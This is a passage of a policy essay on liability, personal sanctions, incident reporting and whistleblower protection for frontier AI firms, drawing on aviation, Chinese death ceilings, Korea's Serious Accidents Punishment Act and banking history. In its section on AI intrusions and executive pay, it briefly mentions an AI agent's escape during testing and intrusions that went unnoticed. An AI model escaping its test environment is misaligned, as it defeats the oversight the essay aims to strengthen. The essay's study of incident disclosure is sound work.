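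A catastrophe could cost more than any company owns. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, cites estimates that Covid cost the United States $16 trillion and Hurricane Katrina $125 billion. A company has no financial reason to prevent damage beyond the amount that would bankrupt it. Friedman proposes making the other frontier developers pay the excess, with the riskiest paying most, so that they would press one another to be careful. A careless company might then rely on its rivals' money, but having to spend everything it has first would limit this. The whole industry would probably still struggle to pay for another pandemic.

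Weil's solution is to make companies pay for the risk of a catastrophe before it happens. When a company causes a smaller accident that could easily have been a disaster, a court would add punitive damages for the larger danger. This requires a victim willing to sue, and Hugging Face chose to partner with OpenAI instead. In the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil conceded that companies might also work to eliminate the small accidents without doing much about the large danger. He would concentrate the extra damages on the accidents most closely connected to that danger.

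Shareholders also pay for decisions that managers made, though they can sometimes sue directors to recover the money. After two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people, Boeing's directors settled such a suit in 2021 for $237.5 million, but their insurers paid.

### Using both

Polinsky and Shavell's division between company liability and personal sanctions seems right for most accidents at an AI company, partly because strict liability holds the company responsible without requiring proof of which of the many people involved was at fault. Personal sanctions matter most when the harm could exceed the value of the company's assets, or when the person who made the decision also controls the company.

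Under the model, a company could even be allowed to refund an employee's fine, as long as the penalties on the company and the employee together equal the harm. The company would then weigh its own money against the employee's incentives, and could be trusted to choose sensibly. This reasoning fails if a disaster would bankrupt the company anyway, or if the founder is in effect deciding whether to refund himself. A ban on repaying fines therefore makes more sense for frontier developers than for the ordinary firms in the model.

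Company liability can also produce the evidence for a case against an individual. US prosecutors offer companies more lenient treatment if they disclose which individuals were involved in the misconduct. This uses the company's knowledge, but it also lets the company decide whom to blame. Slabe's defence would similarly tempt companies to blame an individual, because the easiest way to prove that the precautions were reasonable is to say that one manager ignored them. Prosecutors should therefore insist on seeing senior executives' records before accepting such an account.

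## Protecting incident reports, and what punishment does to them

Any penalty, on a company or a person, depends on someone finding out what happened, and the first people to know are often those who made the mistake. Supporters of the fifth view therefore want to protect incident reports from punishment. They argue that prevention depends on hearing about errors and near misses early, and that people who expect punishment will hide them.

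In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a hill on its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the hill. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by a director of Denmark's aviation regulator, traces the first American reporting system to this crash.

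Some organisations later promised not to blame anyone. In his foreword to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), an aviation industry guide by GAIN Working Group E, the psychologist James Reason says this approach ignored people who knowingly took dangerous risks, often repeatedly, and gave managers no way to distinguish them from people who had made honest errors. Just culture, which replaced it, protects honest errors and keeps punishment for gross negligence and wilful violations. Reason writes that aviation organisations that tried to draw this line judged only about 10 per cent of the actions behind bad events to be culpable. If that is right, most people with something to report need not fear punishment under such a policy.

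### Which reports earn immunity

In 2001 Denmark passed a particularly strong law that requires pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics to report safety incidents or face a fine, according to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024). A controller who reports within 72 hours is immune from prosecution and discipline, unless the event was an accident or involved sabotage, gross negligence, alcohol or drugs. Investigators may give her name to management only if they find gross negligence, substance abuse or a loss of competence. Anyone else who leaks it commits an offence. Her employer can still retrain her or take her off some duties, but only to keep flights safe.

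The law also discourages people from waiting to see whether a colleague speaks up. If a pilot reports a controller's error, the controller is protected only if she has reported it too. She can't be sure the pilot will stay silent, so reporting is the safer choice.

Since 2015 the aviation rules of the European Union (2014) have required similar but weaker protections. Authorities must not start proceedings over an inadvertent breach that they know about only because someone reported it, and employers must not punish the reporter or anyone the report mentions. But these protections don't override national criminal law, so a prosecutor may still be able to bring a case.

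The schemes differ in what loses protection and who decides. The New Zealand, UK and Alaska Airlines rows describe the rules as GAIN Working Group E found them in 2004.

| Scheme | Who draws the line | What loses protection |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | Incident investigators at first | Late reports, accidents, sabotage, gross negligence, substance abuse |
| European Union | The employer, with complaints to a national body | Wilful misconduct, or serious disregard of an obvious risk |
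| New Zealand | The aviation regulator | Recklessness, false information |
| United Kingdom | The aviation regulator | Gross negligence |
| Alaska Airlines | Managers | Intentional disregard of safety, repeated careless errors, late or dishonest reports, crime, substance abuse |

New Zealand's regulator chose to punish only recklessness, although the law also made carelessness an offence. It thought many people in aviation hesitated to report incidents because its promise not to punish carelessness protected them less than a change in the law would.

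Gross negligence is also hard to define. *A system safety perspective of 'Gross Negligence'* (Langejan, 2023), a Lund University thesis, concludes that Europe can't realistically expect to agree on one meaning. So a controller might not know whether her report will protect her until after she has sent it. She can complain to a national body if her employer punishes her, but the European Commission's *On the implementation of Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2020) reports that 11 member states had failed to set one up.

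### What happened to reporting

In 1997 Denmark's freedom of information law required the aviation regulator to reveal the contents of incident reports. In 1998 the regulator received half as many reports as in 1996, according to Christensen. After the 2001 law, flight safety reports rose by more than 75 per cent, and the regulator received 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003). Reports then averaged 3,700 a year until early 2007.

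Reports from air traffic controllers rose more sharply, from 15 in the year before the law to 980 in the first year after it, but that increase overstates the effect of protection. The law also made reporting compulsory, and many of the new reports were of kinds that nobody had filed before. A fairer comparison is the number of reported cases in which two aircraft came closer than the rules allow, which rose from 15 in the year before the law to between 40 and 50 in the year after. Even that rise could be due as much to the threat of a fine for not reporting as to the promise of immunity.

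The 1998 drop is better evidence, because Christensen mentions no change in the duty to report at that time. It suggests that people report less when they expect exposure, although the exposure was to the press and public rather than to a court.

More reports are useful only if they make flying safer. The Danish regulator noticed many cases of aircraft straying onto runways and began a safety campaign in autumn 2002. Further analysis traced the problem mostly to leisure flying at one airport with a complicated layout and many training flights. Reported cases among private pilots rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, then fell to nine by 2006. The total number of reports stayed steady, so pilots were probably making fewer mistakes rather than hiding them, though the number of runway cases is small.

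Reports to the EU's central database rose from just over 200,000 in 2015 to 291,458 in 2019. The accident rate fell from 3.5 to 1.3 per million flights after the European rules took effect. The European Commission thinks the rules probably helped, but it could not separate their effect from that of other safety measures.

Even with legal protection, some people don't report everything they should. In an online survey of 539 European pilots, a third said they had failed to report safety information or had reported less than they should. In an earlier survey of Australian pilots, who had no equivalent legal protection, the figure was 53 per cent. The surveys covered different people at different times, so the law may explain only part of the gap, or none of it.

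Evidence from medicine supports this. In the 1990s Amy Edmondson compared eight hospital units and found that the better-led ones had more recorded drug errors, probably because nurses there felt safer admitting mistakes. Eight units can't prove much, but the study does show that a low error count can be a bad sign. In the patient safety magazine PSQH, Sidney Dekker and Tom Laursen write that reports to confidential systems have fallen sharply or stopped when court proceedings threatened to expose the people who made them.

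### China's death ceilings

Senior officials have much more power over official statistics than nurses and pilots do. *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (Fisman and Wang, 2017) provides the best evidence of how they use it. In February 2004 China's work safety regulator gave each province yearly "death ceilings" for different kinds of accident, aiming to cut deaths nationally by 2.5 per cent that year. Officials who exceeded a ceiling harmed their chances of promotion. In an AEA interview, *Staying beneath the death ceiling* (2017), Fisman gives the example of a provincial leader whose career would be unharmed by 1,300 deaths but harmed by 1,301.

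Reported deaths fell by about 45 per cent between 2005 and 2012. To find out whether officials had reported deaths honestly, Fisman and Wang collected each province's reported deaths and death ceilings for those years, mostly from the *People's Daily*. They divided reported deaths by the ceiling, both for total deaths and for seven narrower categories, such as coal mining, roads and fires. A ratio above one meant that the province had exceeded its ceiling.

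Provinces bunched at or just below the ceiling, and very few finished just above it. Luck affects how many people die in accidents, so with honest reporting the number of provinces at each result should change gradually around the ceiling. For total deaths, the estimated drop at the ceiling was 2.72 (z = −4.23), which would almost never happen by chance. If that figure is in logarithms, as is usual for this test, results just above the ceiling were only about a fifteenth as common as results just below it.

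The break appeared in all eight categories, but at the end of September it was present only in coal mining. In the other seven, it appeared in the last three months of the year. It was smallest for fires and for accidents that killed three or more people, which are harder to conceal.

Officials had some discretion over what to count. A road death counted towards the ceiling only if the victim died within seven days, so officials in a province near its limit had a reason to keep a dying patient alive until the eighth day. Fisman says he and Wang claim only that officials found ways to reclassify deaths, not that deaths went unreported. But some of the national figures are hard to believe. In 2005 China reported about half as many road deaths per person as the United States, and almost exactly the same rate of workplace deaths.

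Some provinces also made the promotion of municipal officials depend on safety targets. Guangdong was first, in 2005, and 20 of 31 provinces had such rules by 2015. In provinces that adopted them during the study, the chance of exceeding a ceiling fell by about 10 percentage points, from 19 per cent. This effect is large but statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level. Deaths measured as a share of the ceiling also fell, but not significantly. Cities may have become safer, or municipal officials may have become more willing to help the province adjust its figures.

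The programme could have both saved lives and led officials to under-report deaths, because either would help an official stay within the ceiling. Suppose a province with a ceiling of 1,300 deaths is heading for 1,400. Its leaders close the worst mines, which saves 60 people, and record 40 accident victims as natural deaths. The province then reports 100 fewer deaths than it was heading for, and nobody can tell from the published total that only 60 were prevented. Fisman and Wang can't rule out real improvements of this kind.

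They had earlier found that politically connected firms had more worker deaths than other firms, and that the gap was smaller in provinces where regulators' promotion depended on safety targets. Their later result also weakens the second finding, because officials in those provinces had more reason to hide deaths. Some of the difference between provinces may therefore come from underreporting.

### A day's silence in Qixia

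At 1:13 p.m. on 10 January 2021 an explosion trapped 22 miners in the Hushan gold mine in Qixia, Shandong province. Managers reached the mine within minutes but didn't tell the city government. An official inquiry found that the companies and local officials then stalled for more than a day, until superiors forced them to confirm the accident, according to Caixin Global's *Local Officials Detained Over Cover-Up of Mine Explosion That Killed 10* (2021). Chinese rules give firms and officials only a few hours to report. Rescuers brought out 11 miners alive. Ten died and one remained missing weeks later.

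The authorities removed the city's Party secretary, Yao Xiuxia, and its mayor within days, and police investigated both over the delay. They also opened a criminal investigation into the mine operator's legal representative for alleged concealment, according to Caixin Global's *Fatal Shandong Gold Mine Explosion Leads to Probe of 45 People* (2021). Another 14 managers and employees faced investigation for their part in causing the explosion. China Daily reported that the inquiry held 45 people accountable, 28 of them officials.

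Yao had expected the miners to be rescued, according to the inquiry report cited in Sixth Tone's *Mayor, Party Secretary Detained Over Shandong Mine Explosion*. If all 22 had come out alive, she might have had no serious accident to explain, so waiting may have seemed worth the risk. But it was a very poor gamble, because nobody can hide 22 missing miners for long. Calculations about penalties depend on people judging the odds sensibly, and someone in a panic may not.

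### When disclosure pays

Defenders of personal sanctions can reply that a legislature could punish concealment more heavily than the accident itself. This works in principle, but the extra penalty often has to be enormous.

Suppose a manager loses a year's pay if she reports an accident, and there is a 10 per cent chance that it comes out if she doesn't. If she hides it and it comes out, she loses the same year's pay plus an extra penalty for concealment. With an extra penalty of four years' pay, hiding the accident costs her half a year's pay on average, so she hides it. Reporting is better for her only if the extra penalty exceeds nine years' pay.

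More generally, let A be the penalty for the accident, C the extra penalty for concealment and q the chance that a hidden accident is discovered. A manager who reports the accident receives penalty A, and one who hides it receives q(A + C) on average. Reporting therefore brings the smaller expected penalty when C/A is greater than (1 − q)/q. If a manager who reports bears only a fraction s of the accident penalty, this threshold falls to s/q − 1. The table gives the break-even value of C, in multiples of A, for a range of values of q.

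| Chance that a hidden accident comes out | Extra penalty with no discount for reporting | Extra penalty if reporting cuts A by 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | None needed |
| 20% | 4 | 0 |
| 10% | 9 | 1 |
| 5% | 19 | 3 |
| 2% | 49 | 9 |

If discovery is likely, the reply succeeds, and a concealment penalty about equal to the accident penalty is enough to deter concealment. As discovery becomes less likely, the concealment penalty needed soon exceeds anything a court would impose. The concealment penalty also can't be much heavier than the accident penalty if the accident penalty is already the loss of a career or several years in prison. This is a serious problem for the view that leaders should lose office after any grave accident, because under that view the accident penalty is large even for a leader who did nothing wrong.

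China already fines the head of a firm 60 to 100 per cent of a year's income for concealing an accident or reporting it late. The fine for the accident itself ranges from 40 per cent for the least serious grade to 100 per cent for the most serious. If a regulator adds the two fines together, the head of a firm can expect to pay less by reporting one of the least serious accidents once the chance of discovery is above 29 to 40 per cent, depending on the size of the concealment fine. For the most serious accidents the threshold is 50 to 63 per cent, although those are also the hardest to hide. Bans and lost promotions would change these figures.

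A heavy penalty for late reporting can also discourage managers from reporting at all. Once a manager is a day late, she is already liable for the penalty, and reporting only makes it certain. A better rule would raise the penalty gradually as the delay grows, so that she always does better by reporting today than tomorrow.

### Intrusions that AI companies found themselves

The chance of discovery is probably low for many AI incidents. Hugging Face noticed that it had been broken into but didn't know who was behind it. Several other intrusions in 2026, including three that Anthropic had missed at the time, became public only because AI companies reviewed their own tests and disclosed what they found. A company that had decided against such a review might never have had anything to report.

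California's frontier AI law, SB 53, gives developers 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). But the law doesn't define "discover", as Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* points out. An executive can therefore keep the reporting period from starting by never ordering a review of old tests. Legislators could close this gap by requiring companies to conduct regular reviews and keep test logs for outside auditors to check.

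A large developer can be fined at most $1 million per violation for failing to report. Suppose disclosing an intrusion would cost a company $50 million in lost contracts and legal fees, and a hidden intrusion has a 10 per cent chance of coming out. Being caught would have to cost the company more than $450 million on top of that $50 million before disclosure became the cheaper choice. Customers' anger at a cover-up might account for some of the extra cost, but the fine would add almost nothing.

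Protection works better for a company's staff than for the company itself, because no regulator can grant it immunity from bad publicity. Under a just culture policy, the on-call employees who saw no need to stop OpenAI's test in June could admit this without being punished, unless they had been grossly negligent. Investigators could then ask why the risk had looked small. Even if OpenAI had good reason to dismiss two of the people who helped investigate the break-in, their colleagues may now be more reluctant to write down what they find.

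Executives need a different rule, because a company could otherwise protect its leaders from sanctions by putting the evidence against them in an incident report. The European aviation rule partly avoids this because it prevents proceedings only when the authorities learnt of the breach solely through a report. An AI law could similarly protect what an engineer reports, while letting investigators use e-mails and test logs against an executive who ignored her.

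Regulators should also be careful about tying executives' pay to the number of incidents. Death counts are about as hard to disguise as any safety measure, but Chinese officials seem to have adjusted them anyway. An AI company decides whether an agent's escape was a "critical safety incident" or a minor fault in a test, so its incident count would be far easier to adjust. Executives' pay could instead depend on how quickly they fix problems that staff report.

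### Whistleblowers

Whistleblowers raise the chance of discovery. If ten employees know about a hidden incident and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of telling the authorities, the chance that at least one does is 40 per cent. If legal protection raised each employee's chance to 20 per cent, the combined chance would be 89 per cent. The extra penalty for concealment needed to make disclosure the better choice would then fall from one and a half times the accident penalty to about an eighth of it.

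Most whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, but not people who report a danger that no law yet covers. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that in 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, risked losing nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after media coverage. In June 2024, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for the right to warn the public about such dangers.

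SB 53 partly does this by banning retaliation against covered employees who report catastrophic risks and by requiring an anonymous reporting channel. If an employee shows that retaliation probably occurred, the company must prove that it had independent, legitimate reasons for its action. But the law covers only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. A contractor, or a product engineer who happened to see a worrying test result, could easily fall outside the law.

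European protection is broader in this respect. Since August 2026, people who report breaches of the EU's AI Act, including contractors and former employees, have had the same protection as other whistleblowers, according to the German article *Whistleblower & KI-Sicherheit*. The company must prove that a later dismissal or pay cut had nothing to do with the report. However, the protection covers breaches of the Act rather than every danger.

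The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, would cover contractors and protect people who report that a company failed to respond properly to a specific danger to the public, even if that danger is not yet illegal. Grassley tried to fast-track the bill in late September 2026, but it was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push* describes a confidential portal that New York's attorney general has opened for AI workers. Such a channel may attract few reports if staff expect to suffer for using it. The EU's aviation safety agency believes that trust and the expected consequences affect reporting more than the existence of a channel does, according to the Flight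 Safety Foundation.

Retaliation is hard to prove, so legislators could also pay people to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects in large cases. At those rates, the reward from a $1 million fine under SB 53 would be at most $300,000, much less than the equity Kokotajlo stood to lose. A reward scheme for AI whistleblowers would therefore need either much larger company fines or a fixed payment.

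## Whether personal sanctions reduce accidents

Most people who want leaders to lose their pay, posts or freedom after a serious incident believe this will help prevent another. Researchers have rarely been able to test that belief well. They need a comparison group, because workplace deaths in many countries have been falling for decades and might have kept falling without any new law. The British evaluation of named duties for bankers had no such group, so it could not show whether the rules had prevented any failures. Researchers also need an outcome that is hard to manipulate, since Chinese officials whose careers depended on death counts found ways to adjust them. And they need to separate the effect of punishing leaders from that of punishing companies, which is difficult when one law does both.

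South Korea comes closest to a test of whether personal sanctions reduce accidents. Under its Serious Accidents Punishment Act, chief executives can face prison when a worker dies. The Act applied to larger firms two years before smaller ones, so researchers can use the smaller firms as a comparison group. Deaths are also harder to hide than most outcomes. But the Act also penalizes companies, so even a clear drop in deaths would not show which penalty had worked.

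### What the Korean Act demands

South Korea's *Serious Accidents Punishment Act* (2021, translated by the Korea Legislation Research Institute) requires the person in charge of a business to run a safety management system with enough staff and money, carry out a plan to stop any accident from happening again, obey government orders to correct faults, and take the management steps that other safety laws require.

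A South Korean executive whose breach of duty causes a worker's death faces at least a year in prison, a fine of up to 1 billion won (about $700,000), or both. The company faces a fine of up to 5 billion won unless it took proper care in supervising the executive. If nobody dies but the accident badly injures at least two people, or at least three people get the same kind of illness from their work, the executive faces up to seven years in prison or a fine of up to 100 million won. A second conviction within five years raises the executive's maximum penalty by half.

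Prosecutors must show both a breach and a link between that breach and the accident, so the Act does not punish leaders simply for holding office. It covers whoever represents and supervises the business, "or a person who takes charge of safety and health affairs in a ...". That last clause gives companies a reason to appoint a chief safety officer and argue that he is the one responsible. The Act also applies to the heads of ministries, local governments and public enterprises.

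South Korea's Serious Accidents Punishment Act took effect in January 2022 for firms with at least 50 employees and for construction projects worth at least 5 billion won. Since January 2024 it has also covered smaller firms and projects. Firms with fewer than five employees are exempt.

### Investigations and sentences

Investigators have been slow. The National Assembly Research Service, which advises the Korean parliament, examined all 1,252 suspected violations and announced in August 2025 that 917 (73 per cent) were still under investigation, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Director Lee*. Courts had acquitted in 10.7 per cent of cases, compared with 3.1 per cent for crime in general, and had suspended 85.7 per cent of prison sentences, compared with 36.5 per cent. The average fine was 72.8 million won (about $50,000), far below the maximum for either a leader or a company.

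BizHankook's *3 Years of the Serious Accidents Punishment Act* reports a count by an employers' federation of the 31 rulings up to the end of 2024. Four ended in prison, 23 in suspended sentences, two in fines and two in acquittals. In 24 of the 29 convictions, the leader had failed to set up a procedure for finding and fixing hazards, and in 22 the leader had no standards for judging safety managers' work.

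The first two sentences under the Act suggest that a chief executive with a record of earlier safety accidents is more likely to go to prison. Both cases involved a single death and a settlement with the bereaved family. One chief executive received a suspended sentence of 18 months. The other went to prison for a year, and The Asia Business Daily attributed the difference to that executive's record of earlier accidents.

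The number of people indicted rose from 12 in 2022 to 185 in 2025, and the number sentenced rose from 28 in 2023 to 100 in 2025, according to Herald Business' *National Assembly Library publishes data report on serious industrial accidents* (2026). Executives therefore had more reason to fear the Act in 2025 than in its first two years.

Employers and unions both complain that the law misses large companies. The employers' federation warned that if courts continued as they had begun, only the heads of small and medium-sized firms would be punished. A construction workers' union said in January 2025 that no large builder with repeated fatal accidents had been punished. The employers want a milder law and the union wants a harsher one, so their agreement on the facts makes the pattern more believable. The first conviction for workplace manslaughter in the Australian state of Victoria also fits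 the pattern, since it involved a small firm whose director had been driving the forklift himself.

Korea had 0.39 workplace deaths per 10,000 workers in 2023, according to The Korea Herald's *Workplace deaths hit record low in Q1, driven by small businesses* (2026), so a firm with 100 workers has about a 0.4 per cent chance of a death each year. If its chief executive then has the same 13 per cent chance of prison as the defendants in those 31 rulings, her yearly chance of going to prison under the Act is about 1 in 2,000. Spending enough on safety to halve the risk of a death would lower it to 1 in 4,000. Both figures are probably too high, because some investigations will never reach a court. Executives also have reason to fear an investigation or a suspended sentence, and some may overestimate the danger after reading about a famous case.

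### The Aricell fire

The most famous case followed a fire that killed 23 workers on 24 June 2024 at the Hwaseong factory of Aricell, a lithium battery maker. In September 2025 a district court sentenced the chief executive, Park Soon-kwan, and his son, who ran operations, to 15 years each. These were the harshest sentences since the Act took effect, according to The Korea Herald's *Aricell CEO’s sentence cut to 4 years in deadly fire case*. In April 2026 an appeal court cut the father's sentence to four years and the son's to seven. The Supreme Court upheld both sentences and the company's fine of 800 million won on 20 October, according to The Korea Times' *Battery CEO's 4-year sentence upheld over fire that killed 23, mostly foreigners* (2026).

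Park's lawyers argued that he was chief executive in name only. The courts rejected this and held that he bore the duties the Act imposes. They also found that Aricell's risk-assessment rules did not adequately cover the specific danger of lithium batteries exploding, so having a general safety procedure was no defence. But the appeal court did not find enough evidence that Park had handed much of the business to his son to evade responsibility.

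The appeal court acquitted the son on some charges about emergency exits because it read the regulations as requiring an exit for each building rather than for each floor. Of the 23 victims, 21 were found in the second-floor work area, with partitions and a temporary wall between them and the way out.

The appeal court also shortened the sentences because the company's leaders had reached settlements with bereaved families. Settlements benefit families, and defendants would have little reason to pay if courts ignored settlements in sentencing. But a wealthy executive who expects a settlement to shorten a prison sentence has less reason to fear prison. If the company pays the settlement, the executive also avoids the expense, much as if the company had reimbursed a fine.

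### Deaths since 2022

Korea's labour ministry counted 644 workplace deaths in 2022 and 605 in 2025 (Herald Business), an average fall of about 2 per cent a year. There were 598 deaths in 2023 (Kyunghyang Shinmun) and 589 in 2024, according to Jeong (2026), a lawyer at the firm Daeryun.

The ministry's series begins in 2022, the year the Act took effect, so it has no earlier figures for comparison. It also includes only deaths that may have involved a breach of safety law, so officials have some discretion over what to count. An older series based on workers' compensation shows a long decline before the Act. *Challengeable Legislation Against Fatal Occupational Accidents in Republic of Korea* (Kang, 2022) reports that the rate fell from 15.56 deaths per 100,000 workers in 2000 to 4.31 in 2021. The number of deaths in that series fell by nearly 4 per cent a year between 2017 and 2021. The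 two series count different things, but there is no sign in either that the decline sped up once executives could go to prison.

The Act's phased start allows a better comparison. It first covered small workplaces in 2024, so if it worked, deaths there should have fallen that year relative to deaths at larger workplaces.

| Size of workplace | Act applies from | Deaths a year, 2022–23 | Deaths a year, 2024–25 | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
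|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 workers or more | January 2022 | 250 | 252 | 111 | 107 |
| Fewer than 50 | See the two rows below | 371 | 345 | 176 | 146 |
| of which 5 to 49 | January 2024 | – | – | 88 | 79 |
| of which fewer than 5 | Exempt | – | – | 88 | 67 |

Average yearly deaths at small workplaces fell by 7 per cent, from 371 to 345, while deaths at larger ones barely changed. The National Assembly Research Service likewise found no significant fall in deaths except at workplaces with 5 to 49 workers. This is the most encouraging evidence for the Act, but the yearly averages probably include deaths at firms exempt from it. Herald Business describes the averages as covering only firms that came under the Act in 2024, but its figure for the first quarter of 2026, 59 deaths, is the same as the ministry's count for all workplaces with fewer than 50 workers. Kyunghyang Shinmun's *올해 1분기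 산재 사고사망자 113명, 2022년 이후 ‘최저치’···산재와의 전쟁 ‘성과’* (2026) reports that count and says 28 of the 59 died at the smallest workplaces, where the Act does not apply.

The latest figures suggest that something other than the Act is reducing deaths. In the first half of 2026 deaths fell by 12 per cent to 253, the lowest for any first half in the series, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *‘산재와의 전쟁’ 1년 만에…상반기 산재 사망자 수 ‘역대 최저치’* (2026). The fall was 24 per cent at the smallest workplaces, about 10 per cent at those with 5 to 49 workers and 4 per cent at larger ones. The smallest workplaces are exempt from the Act, but their deaths had risen the year before, so part of their improvement may be a return to normal. The ministry mostly credits the extra inspections of small workplaces that it began in the second half of 2025.

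### The construction slump

Nearly half of Korea's workplace deaths are in construction, and the Act took effect shortly before a building slump. Construction deaths fell by 19 per cent, from 341 in 2022 to 276 in 2024. Over the same two years, the number of buildings started each year fell by about 28 per cent, while employment in the industry fell by less than 3 per cent, according to figures in BizHankook.

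Between 2022 and 2024, deaths per worker fell by about 17 per cent but deaths per building started rose by about 13 per cent, so whether building sites appear to have become safer depends on the measure. A tower begun in 2022 may still be under construction in 2024, so building starts exaggerate how far work had fallen by then. Employment probably understates the decline in work, because people with jobs in a slump may work fewer days. Measuring deaths per hour worked on sites would resolve much of this uncertainty. Until somebody does that, the fall in construction deaths is poor evidence for or against the Act.

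Deaths at the 20 largest builders, which the Act has covered from the start, numbered 33 in 2022, 28 in 2023 and 35 in 2024, according to Daeryun. These numbers are too small to show a trend, but they don't show the steady fall one would expect if the heads of those companies had become much more careful.

### A comparison of covered and exempt firms

Park, Woo and Lee made the most careful attempt to isolate the Act's effect, in the *American Journal of Industrial Medicine*. Using national accident figures from 2017 to 2023, they compared the change in the accident rate at firms the Act covered with the change at firms it did not yet cover. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that affected both groups equally, such as a recession or a new safety technology.

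There was no statistically significant fall in injuries or deaths. Disease rates did fall significantly in construction, but this is hard to attribute to the Act, because many occupational diseases take years to develop and because testing several outcomes in several industries will sometimes show an effect by chance.

The study doesn't show that the Act failed. It covers only two years, in which courts sentenced few people. Firms with fewer than 50 workers had also known since January 2021 that the Act would soon apply to them, so some may have improved their safety early, which would hide the Act's effect on larger firms. With about 250 deaths a year at larger workplaces, chance alone typically moves the total by about 16, so a 10 per cent improvement would be difficult to detect in two years. A fall of a third would have been much easier to detect.

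### Bulletproof documents

Builders responded to the Act by appointing chief safety officers and setting up or enlarging safety departments. But a safety manager told a reporter in March 2022, a few weeks after the Act took effect, that the only thing it had increased on his site was the paperwork headquarters demanded. Others spoke of preparing "bulletproof documents" for the boss, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Busy Preparing 'Bulletproof Documents' for the Boss*. Lawyers were concentrating on the link prosecutors must prove between the boss's failings and the accident.

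A few early complaints are weak evidence, since people often complain about new paperwork that turns out to be useful. But three years later Choi Myeong-ki, a professor who studies industrial sites, was still saying that companies had the required staff and departments on paper while little worked on site. This is partly because most of the convictions concerned missing procedures and standards, which a company can write in an office. A chief executive who wants to avoid prison will naturally start with the documents that earlier defendants lacked.

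Park and Hahn (2024), in *Can the Serious Accidents Punishment Act Reduce Serious Accidents?*, used game theory to show that heavier liability for employers does not guarantee fewer accidents, and that one has to consider how much control employers have over their workers. For example, a chief executive who buys safety harnesses cannot watch whether everyone on a roof is wearing one.

Kyunghyun Kim and Sungmin Seo studied a different drawback. The Asia Business Daily's *Keimyung University Professor Kyunghyun Kim's Team Empirically Analyzes* reports their finding that firms in accident-prone industries received lower scores for environmental and social performance after the Act. They think spending on compliance displaced longer-term investment. Their explanation may be right, but a society could reasonably accept lower scores in exchange for fewer deaths, and the study did not measure deaths.

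### Fines on profits and more inspections

Korea's most recent reforms rely more on company penalties and inspections than on longer prison terms. On 1 October 2026 parliament voted 161 to 52 to let the government fine a company up to 5 per cent of its operating profit if it has broken safety rules and three or more of its workers die within a year (The Korea Times, *Nat'l Assembly passes bill introducing profit-based penalties over workplace deaths*, 2026). A fine that grows with profits is harder for a large company to treat as a running cost. But a firm with two deaths will have a strong reason to dispute whether a third death was work-related, much as Chinese provinces did near their death ceilings.

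The ministry also plans to survey 100,000 high-risk workplaces. From 8 December, a new law will transfer some of its inspection powers to local governments, according to The Korea Times' *Labor minister urges tougher action on industrial accidents* (2026). Jeong writes that the Supreme Court's sentencing commission is drafting guidelines for sentencing individuals under the Act. These guidelines aren't binding on judges, but they usually influence sentences. The Act's own effect will be harder to measure from 2026 onwards because inspections, company fines and sentences are all changing at the same time.

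### Bankers who could lose their own money

The best evidence that personal liability changes leaders' behaviour comes from nineteenth-century banking. In *For Richer, for Poorer* (2021), Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran studied New England banks between 1867 and 1880. Bankers usually owned shares in their own banks, and shareholders could owe extra money if a bank failed. Creditors could also take property that a banker's wife had brought into the marriage. New laws then protected the wife's property, but only for couples who married after the change, so two bankers in the same region could have quite different amounts to lose depending on when they married.

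Banks whose managers married after the change, and so had less to lose, borrowed more relative to their capital. They broke lending rules more often and were more likely to renew bad loans. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. The effect was strongest among bankers with wealthy wives, as one would expect if the wives' property explained the difference.

Unlike the Korean design, this one can separate the effect of personal liability from that of company liability, because the change affected the banker's household and left the bank's own liability alone. Losses in a depression are also hard to hide. Felipe Aldunate and colleagues later found a similar result for the Great Depression. They compared about 4,200 American banks in neighbouring states and found that the rate of bank distress was 29 per cent higher where shareholders had only limited liability.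 Most of those shareholders were not executives, though, so this is weaker evidence about sanctions on leaders.

Neither study is about punishment for breaking a safety rule. A New England banker lost his money if his bank failed, whether or not he had done anything wrong. Because no prosecutor had to prove wrongdoing, the loss was nearly certain after a failure, unlike prison after a serious accident under the Korean Act.

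### What clawbacks changed

Research on clawbacks shows how executives can shift a risk rather than reduce it. Lilian Chan and colleagues found in 2012 that American companies corrected their published accounts less often after voluntarily adopting clawbacks. Their second study, in 2015, found that managers at such companies relied less on accounting choices to inflate reported profits and more on business decisions, such as cutting research spending, and that the total amount of manipulation hardly fell.

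Companies that chose clawbacks may have been improving their accounts anyway. That would affect the first result more than the second, because becoming more honest gives a company no reason to start cutting research to raise this year's profit. An AI executive whose bonus depended on a few measured safety tests could similarly neglect work that nobody measures in order to improve the results of those tests.

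### Nursing homes and inspectors

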